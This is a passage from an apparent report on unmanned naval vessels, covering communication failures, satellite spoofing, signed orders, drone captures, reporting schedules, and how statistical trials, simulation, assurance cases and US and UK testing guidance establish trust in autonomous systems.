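Communication links can also fail without enemy interference. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that a global outage of the Starlink satellite network in August 2025 left two dozen US Navy unmanned vessels drifting off California and halted operations for almost an hour. It was one of several Navy test disruptions linked to Starlink in which operators could not connect with their boats. The network's nearly 10,000 satellites make it hard for an enemy to destroy, but they do not help when the whole network goes down.

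A second link protects the vessel only if it uses a different network. Orders that the vessel can follow without a link protect it better, because jamming then has much less effect.

### False positions

Jamming can also block satellite navigation, which leaves a receiver unable to calculate its position. Spoofing is harder to notice because counterfeit signals make the receiver calculate a false position with no sign of a fault. To the officer on the frigate, the vessel's reported track would look exactly as expected.

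Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam, in *Future of Maritime Autonomy*, tested how quickly people notice a false satellite position. They put 60 navigation students, in groups, on a simulated ship's bridge off Land's End in Britain and made the satellite position drift by 300 metres every two minutes. The students took eight minutes on average to notice. By then the position was 1.2 kilometres out, and the radar picture visibly no longer matched the coastline on the electronic chart. Even students who noticed within three minutes struggled to work out which way the position had shifted, and several groups did not think to check the radar or gyrocompass.

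In a questionnaire before the exercise, 82.5% of the students said they trusted their navigation systems only slightly, but this stated caution did not make them check the systems. They were inexperienced, and experienced sailors would probably have compared instruments sooner. But each watch lasted only ten minutes, too short to show how long the slowest groups might have taken. Remote operators have less information than these students did, because they depend entirely on data and nobody aboard can look out of the window.

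Software can compare positions continuously. The vessel estimates its position from its speed and compass heading, and raises an alarm when this differs from the satellite position by more than

e + c × t,

where e is the normal error of the satellite position, c is the speed of the strongest likely current, and t is the time since the two positions last agreed. Let e be 200 metres and c be 1 metre per second, or about 2 knots. In still water, the drift in the simulator would set off the alarm after about 2 minutes 15 seconds.

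A slower drift could stay within the allowance for current. The vessel therefore also needs checks whose errors do not grow with time, such as depth readings from the run-time monitor's sounder or the bearing of a charted lighthouse. These checks would also help it detect a breach of the 200-metre position constraint in its orders.

### False targets

An enemy can also deceive the vessel about other ships. A ship can broadcast another ship's name, and a decoy can imitate a warship's signals, as in the hospital ship scenario. Palbar Misas and colleagues also cite demonstrations in which inputs designed to mislead AI confused the software on real autonomous vessels. The officer would receive an ordinary contact report, perhaps with a high confidence score.

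The vessel needs to check a ship's broadcast identity against a second kind of evidence that is difficult to fake. A fishing boat can broadcast a tanker's name, but it cannot easily appear 250 metres long to both a radar and a camera. The vessel should also report what each sensor detected, because an officer cannot check an identification from the word "tanker" alone.

A decoy can do harm even if nobody fires at it. If an unmanned vessel breaks its silence to report the decoy, it may reveal its position.

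### Forged and altered orders

A forged order could send an unmanned vessel anywhere. Brutzman and colleagues propose "data-centric security", which protects each message itself, whatever network carries it.

| Step | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Structured message | Software can reject an order with a missing part or an impossible value | The order may still be a bad one |
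| Compression | The order takes less time to send over a weak link and loses no content | Compression alone protects nothing |
| Digital signature | The order came from the holder of a particular key, and nobody has changed it since | Someone may have stolen the key or be resending an old order |
| Encryption | Only a holder of the right key can read the order | An enemy can still detect the transmission |
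| Acknowledgement | The frigate learns that the vessel received the order | The vessel may be unable to carry it out |

Compression must come before encryption, because encrypted data look random and hardly compress. Each order must also be put into one standard form before it is signed. Otherwise, a harmless difference in spacing between two copies of the same order would make the signature check fail.

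A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Software on the frigate calculates a short digest of the order and signs it with a private key. The vessel checks the signature against the order with the matching public key. If somebody changes "2 miles" to "1 mile" on the way, the digest changes and the check fails. The vessel does not need the private key, so a captor could not take that key from the vessel and sign orders to other vehicles.

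An enemy can record a signed order and send it again later, and its signature will still be valid. Each order therefore needs a serial number and an expiry time that the signature also covers, and the vessel should reject any order whose number it has already received.

Brutzman and colleagues treat key distribution, one of the hardest parts, as a separate matter. If the frigate sinks, the vessel must be able to recognise orders from the ship that takes over. If an enemy steals the frigate's private key, the vessel must stop accepting orders signed with it, but the vessel cannot receive the warning while out of contact. The navy could limit both problems by loading the second ship's public key before launch and making the keys expire soon after the patrol.

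Acknowledgements cannot remove all doubt either. If each message has an 80% chance of getting through, the frigate will receive an acknowledgement for 64% of its orders. When no acknowledgement arrives, there is still about a 44% chance that the vessel received the order. If the frigate acknowledges the acknowledgement, the same doubt applies to that last message. The officer should therefore write orders that are safe whether or not a later message arrives. For example, "Leave at 06:00 on Thursday unless told to stay" is safer than "stay until told to leave".

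None of these steps protects against a valid order from a deceived commander. If a decoy convinces the commander that a hospital ship is hostile, the order to attack it can still have the right structure, a valid signature and a prompt acknowledgement. An insider with access to the keys could also send a valid order. Only 2.5% of the answers in the student questionnaire identified insiders as a threat, although Palbar Misas and colleagues cite research that treats them as a credible one. Requiring a second officer's signature for the most serious orders would help against an insider, but it would help less against deception because both officers might be looking at the same false report.

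Compression, signature and encryption all have published standards and working software. Brutzman and colleagues describe the combination as only partially demonstrated and recommend field tests in which a team plays the enemy. They consider the publicly reported attacks on the encryption standard they use impractical against unmanned vehicles, because those attacks involved sending a server many messages and studying its error replies. This judgment is reasonable as long as the vessel does not reply to messages it rejects.

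### The proposed ledger

Brutzman and colleagues suggest keeping the shared record of orders and other messages as a distributed ledger, with copies in many places and no central keeper. They would build it as a blockchain, in which each entry includes a digest of the one before:

hₙ = H(mₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Here mₙ is the nth message and H is the function that calculates the digest hₙ. If someone alters or removes an old message, the later digests no longer match.

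One purpose of the ledger is to find missing messages. If the vessel never receives an order withdrawing its permission to fire, everything it does afterwards may be unauthorised. Serial numbers already reveal a missing message once a later one arrives. But if the withdrawal is the last message and an enemy jams it, the vessel has no later serial number to check, and a ledger on the frigate cannot help.

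The ledger's other purpose is to answer false accusations. Brutzman and colleagues give the example of an enemy that captures a vehicle, disables its safeguards and makes it attack a neutral ship, then blames a rogue robot or rogue commander. They expect the ledger to prove that the original commander never authorised the attack. It would be useful evidence, but a suspicious government could reply that the navy had sent the order outside the ledger, and the ledger could not disprove this.

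A distributed ledger also works best when its keepers can communicate and agree on new entries, which the vessel and the frigate cannot do during their three days of silence. They also belong to the same navy, which can appoint somebody to keep the official record. A signed log with linked digests, copied to other ships whenever a connection is available, would be simpler and provide most of the benefits. The ledger was still future work in 2020, and the case for signatures does not depend on it.

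### Compromised software and suppliers

Valid orders are little protection if the software that carries them out is compromised. Brutzman and colleagues cite the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson showed how to hide a secret password in a system by altering the compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions. The altered compiler inserted the password into the login program and copied its own alteration into each new compiler. A reviewer could read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software might matter more than trusting a claim that it contains no hidden code.

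The commanding officer would probably notice nothing until the hidden code ran, and might then mistake its effects for an ordinary fault. A signature on a software update shows that the supplier issued it, but not that the supplier's own computers were clean. It is more useful to have two teams build the program separately with different compilers and compare how the two versions behave. The navy can also buy the run-time monitor from a different supplier and prevent the camera software from sending commands to the engine. Hidden code would still be possible, but an attacker would have to corrupt more than one thing.

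Noticing an attack quickly is not always enough. In the students' second exercise, they lost control of the rudder and engines while entering port. They noticed within seconds, but the ship was moving too fast to avoid a collision. The exercise was designed this way, so it does not show how often quick detection fails. It does add to the case for an independent override, but the vessel also needs enough room to stop.

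After an attack, investigators want to examine the equipment. Reuters' *Authorities Investigating Cyber Breaches Aboard Two U.S.-Bound Ships* (2026) reports that US Coast Guard and FBI personnel boarded two commercial vessels in the Gulf of Mexico in August after indications that hackers had broken into the ships' networks. Nobody can inspect the vessel in the strait until it returns, so its software should keep a protected record of every change to itself.

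### Capture at sea

An enemy may find it easier to pick up an unmanned vehicle than to break into its software. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took a US Navy underwater glider from the South China Sea off the Philippines. The crew of the American survey ship *Bowditch*, who were preparing to recover the glider, demanded it back by radio. China returned it five days later, which was enough time to copy its memory and photograph every part. The Pentagon said the glider had been collecting unclassified data such as water temperature and salinity. These affect how sound travels underwater, so the data can help a navy hide its own submarines or find others.

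Iran seized US sail drones (small unmanned surveillance vessels) twice in 2022. According to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*, a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guards began towing one away in the Persian Gulf in late August, but released it under pressure from US Navy forces. Several days later, an Iranian frigate lifted two out of the Red Sea and returned them the next day. Technicians could have spent hours examining the drones aboard the frigate, which would have been hard to do with a drone under tow.

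A captor can gain the equipment, recordings, orders and any cryptographic keys aboard. On the vessel in the strait, the most sensitive item might be the time and place of the rendezvous, which the captor could use to find a frigate that has spent three days hiding.

Brutzman and colleagues propose encrypting collected data with paired keys. The vessel would carry only the key that encrypts the data, while the frigate would keep the key that decrypts it. A captor would then be unable to read the three days of images stored on board the vessel.

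This does not work for information that the vessel needs to read, such as its charts and the rendezvous, so the navy has to limit what the vessel carries. The orders could send it to a waiting area far from the frigate, and the frigate would approach only after receiving a signed signal that all was well. A captor might extract the vessel's signing key and fake that signal, so the frigate should also send a helicopter to look at the vessel.

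An unmanned vessel could erase its encryption keys if somebody opened the hull. Erasing all its data would be a mistake, because an inquiry might need the log to find out whether the vessel had hit a fishing boat. If the log is encrypted and the vessel erases only the keys aboard, a navy that recovers the vessel can still read the log with its own copy of the keys.

Limiting the data stored on a drone does not prevent a captor from examining its hardware. In September 2026, Iran displayed a US underwater drone that it said it had captured in the Strait of Hormuz. The Pentagon said the drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, according to Ali and Brock's *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). A US military spokesman described it as an older model that collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. By contrast, *Prize catch beneath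 the waves* (2026), published by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, suggests that the capture could expose advanced technology, navigation data and intelligence about the seabed. Two weeks later, the Revolutionary Guards announced that they would begin to reverse-engineer the drone, according to Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026).

Iran and the United States each had a reason to exaggerate. The submersible drone Iran captured had been surveying the area, so even unclassified data could show which waters interested the US Navy. Iran also published close-up footage of the drone's sensors, panels and fasteners, which encryption could not have hidden. Trevithick (2026), in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, considers the loss significant but notes that the drone's design allows the Navy to risk it in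 contested waters.

A navy also has less reason to fight over a vehicle it can easily do without. A week after that capture, the US military said it had destroyed two small Iranian boats that were trying to take a sail drone. Toropin (2026) notes in *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* that the military has long described the drones' technology as commercially available and not sensitive. Iranian state media had reported an attack on two fishing boats off the country's southern coast and said several fishermen were missing. If these were the same boats, people may have died over a vehicle whose technology the US military itself described as not sensitive. A commander should know before launch what the vehicle is worth and what force, if any, would be justified to keep it.

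In December 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have broken into the control system of a Corsair, a 24-foot US drone boat, and steered it remotely onto the Iranian shore. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Claims to Have Captured a Saronic Corsair Sea Drone* (2026) notes that they gave no evidence, and says a technical failure or a physical capture is more likely because the control link would be heavily encrypted. That seems right, although a stolen key or compromised software could get around the encryption, and false satellite signals could divert a boat without interfering with the control link.

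When a boat is lost, the commander of the remaining boats needs to know why. An engine failure might require an inspection, while a stolen cryptographic key would mean replacing keys across the fleet. The best evidence may be aboard the lost boat, so a vehicle's occasional reports should include its engine condition, the number of the last order it accepted and any disagreement between its position sources.

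### Silence and reporting

Every report the vessel transmits can help an enemy find it, because an enemy with receivers in two places can take a bearing on the transmission from each and plot where the bearings cross. But if the vessel never reports, the officer may not learn for days that it has been captured.

Suppose each report carries a 2% chance that an enemy locates the vessel. Reporting every six hours over the three-day patrol means 12 transmissions and about a 21% chance of discovery. Reporting once a day reduces this to about 6%. But if trouble stops the reports at a random time, the officer will wait an average of 12 hours for the first missed report, compared with three hours on the six-hour schedule. The better schedule depends on what the officer could do with the earlier warning. If no ship could reach the strait within a day, learning nine hours sooner may not be worth the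 extra risk.

The frigate's crew can program the vessel with irregular reporting times before launch, so that an enemy does not know when to listen but the officer still notices a missed report. Every report should also be the same length. If the vessel transmits only when it finds a listed ship, an enemy who cannot read the message can still guess what it means.

The Naval Postgraduate School's idea of "network-optional warfare" builds on the way ships have worked independently and stealthily for centuries. As Brutzman and colleagues describe it, forces would communicate deliberately and as little as possible, using compact messages and sometimes light instead of radio. Light is harder to intercept from a distance but needs a clear line of sight to the receiver, so it would be more useful near the rendezvous than over the horizon.

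Receiving also reveals much less than transmitting. A shore station could broadcast signed orders at set times while both the frigate and the vessel stayed silent. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire on Wednesday, the station could recall the vessel that day. The vessel would need to keep its receiver working, and the officer would not know whether the recall had arrived, but the vessel could stop following Monday's orders before Thursday.

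The vessel could also drop a small buoy that sends its report an hour later. At 12 knots, the vessel could be 12 nautical miles away by then, so an enemy who took bearings on the signal would find the buoy. The officer would get the news an hour late, which is still much better than waiting until Thursday.

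## What testing can and cannot prove

The officer should send the vessel on the strait patrol only if it has a better than 99% chance of avoiding a collision, which gives testers a target. A manufacturer may truthfully report that its vessel has never hit anything, but how much that proves depends on how many patrols the vessel has made, in what conditions and with which version of its software.

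### From single parts to ordinary crews

Testing usually moves from single parts to the whole vessel, and from the engineers who built it to the sailors who will use it.

| Stage | What testers do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Run one part alone, such as a steering motor or the program that recognises ships | A motor that overheats, or a program that mistakes tugs for trawlers | Faults that appear only when parts work together |
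| Simulation | Run the mission software in a computer model of the vessel and the sea | A badly chosen fallback, or a dangerous combination of traffic and broken equipment | Anything the model leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | Feed simulated sensor signals to the vessel's real computers and controls | Slow processing or faulty wiring | The effect of waves and salt on the sensors and hull |
| Sea trials | Run the whole vessel on the water, usually with its engineers nearby | Leaks, noisy sensors and poor handling in waves | Weather that did not occur, and mistakes that engineers know how to avoid |
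| Operational tests | Give the vessel to an ordinary crew for a realistic mission, with people playing the enemy | Confusing controls and badly written orders | Rare failures, and tricks that the people playing the enemy did not think of |

A result from one stage of testing may not hold at the next. The run-time monitor that keeps the vessel out of foreign waters allowed it 30 seconds to respond. If the vessel's own computer takes 20 seconds longer than the one in the laboratory, the vessel travels about 120 metres farther before it turns. A hardware-in-the-loop test can find that delay before the vessel operates near a real border.

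Testers can also combine the stages. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, which the spacecraft community borrowed from unmanned aircraft, in which two real satellites fly 50 km apart while their software behaves as if they were 1 km apart. At sea, testers could add a simulated tanker to a vessel's radar data while the vessel sails in empty water. The real vessel would then have to make the turn, but without the risk of hitting a tanker. This test cannot show whether the radar would have detected a real tanker, because the simulated one is added directly to the radar data.

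Hobbs and colleagues also describe a method in which the software makes decisions but doesn't carry them out. A navy could run the vessel's navigation software aboard a crewed ship and compare its choices with the crew's. This is an inexpensive way to collect many hours of evidence, but once the two disagree, the ship follows the crew's course, so the navy can't observe what would have happened if it had followed the software's.

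Operational tests need ordinary crews because engineers know the system too well to stand in for its usual users. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what a system does, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. When a vessel will be out of contact, its crew does most of the work before launch. An ordinary watch officer should therefore write the orders for the test, since orders from the designers would show little about those the vessel will get in service.

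### Counting failure-free trials

Let p be the chance that the vessel fails on one trial. If trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 30 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. After 300, it is about 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials if none fail, or 473 if one does.

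The 95% describes the test rather than the vessel, and means that a vessel with a 1% failure rate would get through 299 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. Good vessels can also fail the test. One that fails on 0.2% of trials, a fifth of the rate the officer allows, still has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 299.

The officer needs far less evidence for the empty bay, where the vessel's chance of success only has to be above 2/12. Two successful trials are enough, because a vessel with exactly that chance would succeed twice in a row only one time in 36.

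For equipment that runs continuously, testers count hours. If failures occur at a constant rate and M is the mean time between them, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−T/M). This chance falls to 5% when T ≈ 3M, so showing a mean of at least 1,000 hours with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, or 125 days. Five vessels tested at the same time can accumulate those hours in 25 days. But engines wear, so these tests provide no evidence about how an engine will perform on day 100.

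A vessel that just meets a mean of 1,000 hours between failures has only a 93% chance of completing a 72-hour patrol without a failure. Showing a 99% chance by running one vessel on patrols like the one in the strait would take 299 patrols, or almost two and a half years.

### Why a clean record can mislead

These figures are valid only if the trials are a fair sample of the patrols to come, and sea conditions make that unlikely. Suppose the vessel fails on 0.1% of patrols in clear weather and 10% of patrols in heavy rain. If it rains heavily on a tenth of patrols, the overall failure rate is about 1.1%, which is too high for the strait. If the navy holds all 300 trials in clear weather, the vessel has a 74% chance of finishing them without a failure, but that result would be good evidence only about its performance in clear weather.

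Trials also tend to resemble one another. A team may run ten trials in a day, in the same bay, with the same two boats acting as traffic. If everything that matters stays the same all day, the ten trials will succeed or fail together, and 300 trials over 30 days provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then almost 10% instead of 1%. Most real trials fall between these extremes, so a test report should give the number of different days, places and crews as well as the number of runs.

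The assumption fails completely when an enemy looks for weaknesses. Testers who play the enemy can find some of them, but if they find none, that result cannot be converted into a percentage, because it depends on their skill, how long they had and what they knew about the software.

Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. If a false position causes an intrusion, the vessel's own log will not show it, so a navy needs a separate record of the track, such as one from a shore radar. If the testers notice only half of all intrusions, 299 apparently clean trials show that the failure rate is below about 2%, not 1%.

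The test team also needs to define a failure before testing starts. A team under pressure can easily decide afterwards that a bad run was the operator's fault and should not count. If it discards three such runs and reports 299 clean ones, it will claim an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. With those runs included, the bound is about 2.5%.

### What simulation and earlier data add

Much of the evidence has to come from simulation, since nobody can run hundreds of patrols in every kind of weather. A 2025 UDT conference talk, *What does right look like when evaluating unmanned maritime systems?*, describes synthetic test environments as a necessity for autonomous maritime systems. It also describes measures of mission risk as challenging and highly dependent on data.

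Simulation is most useful for finding failures. Testers can run thousands of combinations of traffic, visibility and equipment faults, then repeat the worst ones at sea. A simulated collision is useful even if the model is crude, because engineers can check whether it also happens on the water.

Using simulation to show that failures are rare is much harder. A simulator might model every fishing boat as returning a strong radar echo, when one in 20 encounters in the real strait is with a wooden boat that returns a weak echo. If the vessel misses one in five of those boats, it fails in 1% of real encounters. The simulator could still run 100,000 encounters without a collision, and the formula would then give an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate, more than 300 times too low. Running another million encounters would lower the bound without making it more accurate.

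The team should check the simulator's predictions against sea trials. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, says that digital models must be coupled with live data that validate and update them. Comparing failures alone is a weak check. If the simulator predicts a failure rate of 0.1% and the vessel completes 50 trials without a failure, that result fits the prediction, but a vessel with a failure rate of 1% would also complete 50 clean trials about 60% of the time. A better check compares something that every trial measures, such as how close the vessel came to other traffic or how early it detected that traffic. The team should write down the predictions before the trial so that nobody can adjust the model to fit the results. Good predictions in clear weather still validate the simulator only for clear weather.

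A validated simulator can reduce the number of sea trials. If engineers treat the earlier evidence as equivalent to *a* clean sea trials, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* more clean trials is about 3/(*a* + *n*). For example, they might count each of 2,000 clean simulated runs as one-twentieth of a sea trial. Then *a* is 100, and the navy needs 199 clean sea trials instead of 299. The saving depends entirely on the one-twentieth figure, which is a judgement. For the wooden boats, the figure should be zero because the simulator does not include them.

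### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. It combines evidence from testing, simulation and design, and can support a strong claim with fewer trials than counting test results alone would require.

| Part | Example for the strait |
|---|---|
| Claim | The vessel will enter foreign waters on fewer than 1% of patrols |
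| Argument | The navigation software stays outside the line, and if it fails, the run-time monitor turns the vessel away. Both would have to fail |
| Evidence | The software came too close on 2 of 100 trial patrols. In 60 trials that forced it towards a mock border, the monitor turned the vessel away every time |
| Doubt | Where the seabed is flat, the depth sounder cannot reveal a false position, so the same false satellite signal could mislead both programs |

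The upper bounds are about 6% for the navigation software and 5% for the monitor. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is about 0.3%, well below the claimed 1%. But if an enemy sends false satellite signals in the flat part of the strait on 2% of patrols, and both programs accept them, the claim is wrong however well each program did in its own trials. The navy would have to add another source of position, keep the vessel away from the flat area or make a weaker claim.

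Engineers call a doubt of this kind a "defeater". *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to describe and manage defeaters, and cites research that uses language models to find them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) sets out a process for the US military in which a team prepares a case, establishes it and maintains it for as long as the system is in use. The evidence for the case can range from the origin of the training data to the results of cybersecurity tests.

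Critics object that people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to find what they hope to find. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Their work became largely a paperwork exercise, and they missed the danger.

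Selective evidence can produce the same result without dishonesty. If a vessel fails on 10% of trials, a team that runs six sets of ten trials has a 92% chance of getting at least one set with no failures. The team may believe that this set shows how the vessel performs now that its early problems are over, and include only that set in the case.

An independent reviewer who gets all the results and is assigned to find defeaters is a partial answer, but reviewers may still disagree. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with people involved in certification, finds that objective criteria for accepting a case are lacking. Suppliers may also want to hide how their products work, and reviewers need to know both safety engineering and data science. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) warns that AI may create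 safety risks that are hard to quantify in a safety case. It says it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve these risks without protection in the wider design, and a run-time monitor is one such protection.

The criticism is serious, but it applies more to how organisations use assurance cases than to the format. Without a written case, a navy would still rely on assumptions about flat seabeds and false signals, but an officer would have no document in which to find them.

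### Readiness levels for trusted autonomy

A readiness level summarises much of this evidence as a number. NASA devised a scale for the maturity of space technology in the 1970s, and it now runs from 1 to 9. Hobbs and colleagues, from US military and space organisations, argue that autonomy needs two scales, because giving a machine authority raises the question of trust as well as maturity.

On one software readiness scale, level 1 is an idea with no code. By level 5, the software has run in real time on a stand-in, such as a drone imitating a spacecraft. At level 7, a prototype works in its final environment or something close to it. At level 8, it has passed all its formal tests, and at level 9, it has succeeded in real missions for several programs.

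The trust scale is based on who has to accept the system. At level 1, the designer is satisfied with its expected performance, and at level 3, a tester finds its performance acceptable and understandable. An operator must find the same in simulation at level 5 and in real operations at level 7. At level 9, the whole community of operators must accept the system, in conditions that include some known to cause errors.

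Scoring trust and readiness separately can help evaluators spot a mismatch they would miss with a single score. A vessel might score 7 for trust and 5 for readiness if its crew has watched it work well in the real strait but its software has never passed formal tests. Those scores suggest overtrust. If they are reversed, the vessel may sit unused. But the trust scale does not measure whether people are right to accept the system. The Patriot crews who trusted their system without question might have given it a high score.

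The levels also lack failure rates, so two vessels at level 8 may have passed tests of very different difficulty. One criterion for level 7 repeats the level 3 wording about early prototype code, although the software should have met full flight standards by level 6. This is probably a copying mistake, but a buyer who wrote the scale into a contract would need to correct it. A vessel's level gives the commanding officer a reason to ask for the test report, but cannot replace it.

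### What official guidance requires

DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect in December 2024 and covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It supplements the weapons directive, DoDD 3000.09, which has its own test requirements. Under the manual, developers never see the independent test data, so they cannot tune the software to pass. The data must include examples unlike the training data and allow for false or faulty inputs. Simulations must cover rare and dangerous conditions. Each program also needs a plan to monitor the system in service and criteria for when to test it again.

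The manual does not set a number of trials. This is reasonable, since a scout in an empty bay needs far fewer than a vessel in a crowded strait, but someone must then choose the number and defend it. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that some collision-avoidance software uses. Hobbs and colleagues use a spacecraft trained this way as their main example. The Pentagon intends to extend the manual to these kinds of AI when methods for testing them mature.

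The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing for calibrated trust and unexpected behaviour during development, partly to avoid costly changes later. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers machines that act physically, warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. It recommends assurance cases, run-time monitors and tests in which people play the enemy. It also notes that removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety towards designers, developers and testers. Programs do not have to follow the guidebook. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a separate manual on cyber testing during development followed in 2026.

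Newer software may break the assumptions behind all this guidance. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) examines AI that plans and carries out tasks over many steps. It says such systems challenge several assumptions, including that behaviour is repeatable and that test evidence stays current. If the same vessel can respond differently to the same encounter, one successful test proves little about how it will respond next time.

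The UK Ministry of Defence's main directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires teams to demonstrate AI throughout its intended operating conditions, including the edges, and to show that it behaves safely outside them. Training data must be separate from the data that an independent team uses to verify the result. If a team tests the AI somewhere other than the final system, it must analyse the differences. The directive also states that the uncertainty will be too great in some applications, and that forces must not adopt AI for these.

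JSP 936 allows a team to argue that the AI's risk is no greater than that of the people or equipment it replaces. This standard is sensible but can be very hard to meet by testing. If crewed boats have one serious collision in 10,000 patrols, showing that an unmanned vessel is no worse would take about 30,000 patrols without a serious collision. A team would have to rely on an assurance case, or compare more frequent events such as near misses.

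The British directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development when the ministry issued it. A practitioner's handbook published since then treats assurance as a continuing cycle, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the duty to monitor AI in service has not yet become concrete contract terms. Without such terms, a navy may have to monitor software whose data belong to the supplier.

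### Fewer overseers and new software rules

The US office that issued Manual 5000.101 has since shrunk. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 as an independent check on the armed services' tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

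The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The naval warfare section fell from 15 authorised civilian posts to 6 in June 2025, and had recovered to 8 by January 2026. The number of programs DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in areas they did not know. Staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach users with undocumented shortfalls.

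Staff also worried that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. In a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026), critics in Congress said that DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programs on that route in February 2026. They also complained that DOT&E's public annual reports had disappeared from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) gives the Pentagon's view that the cuts will save money.

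The services still run their own operational tests of unmanned vessels, but with a smaller DOT&E, fewer outsiders check whether the trials were realistic and whether the team discarded bad runs. People tend to believe their own assurance cases, so this is a real loss, though it will be hard to measure. In an earlier review in December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on testing, including involving testers earlier and getting continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

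The Pentagon changed its rules for approving software in September 2026. Its new instruction encourages developers to use AI but treats the code it writes as "unverified input" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, and developers must record which models and versions they used. These records help investigators trace a fault, but human approval is a weak safeguard if reviewers receive more code than they can read carefully. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the core testing guidance for the Pentagon's fast route for buying software does not fully include what AI needs, so a program has to add separate guidance.

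### Testing an update

After each software update, some or all of the old evidence may no longer apply. If none of it does, the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero. A navy that updates its software every month could then never show a mean of 1,000 hours between failures with one vessel, because the test takes 125 days.

Engineers can keep more of their test evidence after an update if they separate the parts of the software. If an update changes only the program that recognises ships, and that program cannot send commands to the rudder, most of the steering tests remain valid. Some will not, because the vessel may steer differently around a ship that the updated program identifies differently. JSP 936 requires teams to demonstrate satisfactory performance again after a substantive change, including a change of hardware such as a new processor.

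The next step is to run the old and new versions through the same encounters, a method called regression testing. Suppose the old version fails in 60 of 10,000 recorded and simulated encounters and the new one fails in 30. The new version may have fixed 40 of the old failures and introduced 10 new ones. If those 10 all involve small boats at night, the update could make the vessel more dangerous in the strait. JSP 936 requires tests of both existing and new behaviour because software that learns from new data can lose abilities it had before.

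Some trials at sea should follow. If the vessel had 299 clean trials before the update and engineers judge that each should now count as half a trial, it needs about 150 more to support the same claim. These should concentrate on what the update changed and on conditions where the two versions behaved differently. A few more trials may be enough after a minor change to a display, but a new navigation program probably needs a full 299.

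A vessel may need retesting even when its software has not changed. A camera program that learned to recognise ships in summer may do worse in winter light, and a move from open ocean to a crowded strait can make most of the earlier trials irrelevant. Manual 5000.101 therefore requires testers to support timely detection of such changes and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The officer should know before launch which version is aboard and which version the testers used. If an update arrives the night before the patrol, the older version is usually the better choice because its test record supports the decision to go. An update that closes a security hole is harder to refuse. Once an enemy knows about the hole, the old version's clean test record is no longer good evidence, and the officer may have to delay the patrol until the new version has been through at least the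 regression tests.

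## How experience at sea changes trust

Crews soon encounter situations at sea that testers did not think to include. In 2020, a US Navy squadron anchored a test underwater vehicle at sea, and its navigation developed errors because its builders had assumed it would move constantly through the water. The sailors reported the errors to the program office so that engineers could correct them in the production vehicles. Commander Rob Patchin, who led the squadron, described the episode at a conference covered by USNI News.

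### What crews find out

Crews also learn how a vehicle tends to behave. After a month with the vessel in the strait, sailors might notice that it slows down whenever rain clutters its radar, or that it sometimes reports a trawler and its net as two ships. Testers would probably not count either as a failure, but an operator who knows that the vessel slows down in rain will not mistake a late arrival for a breakdown.

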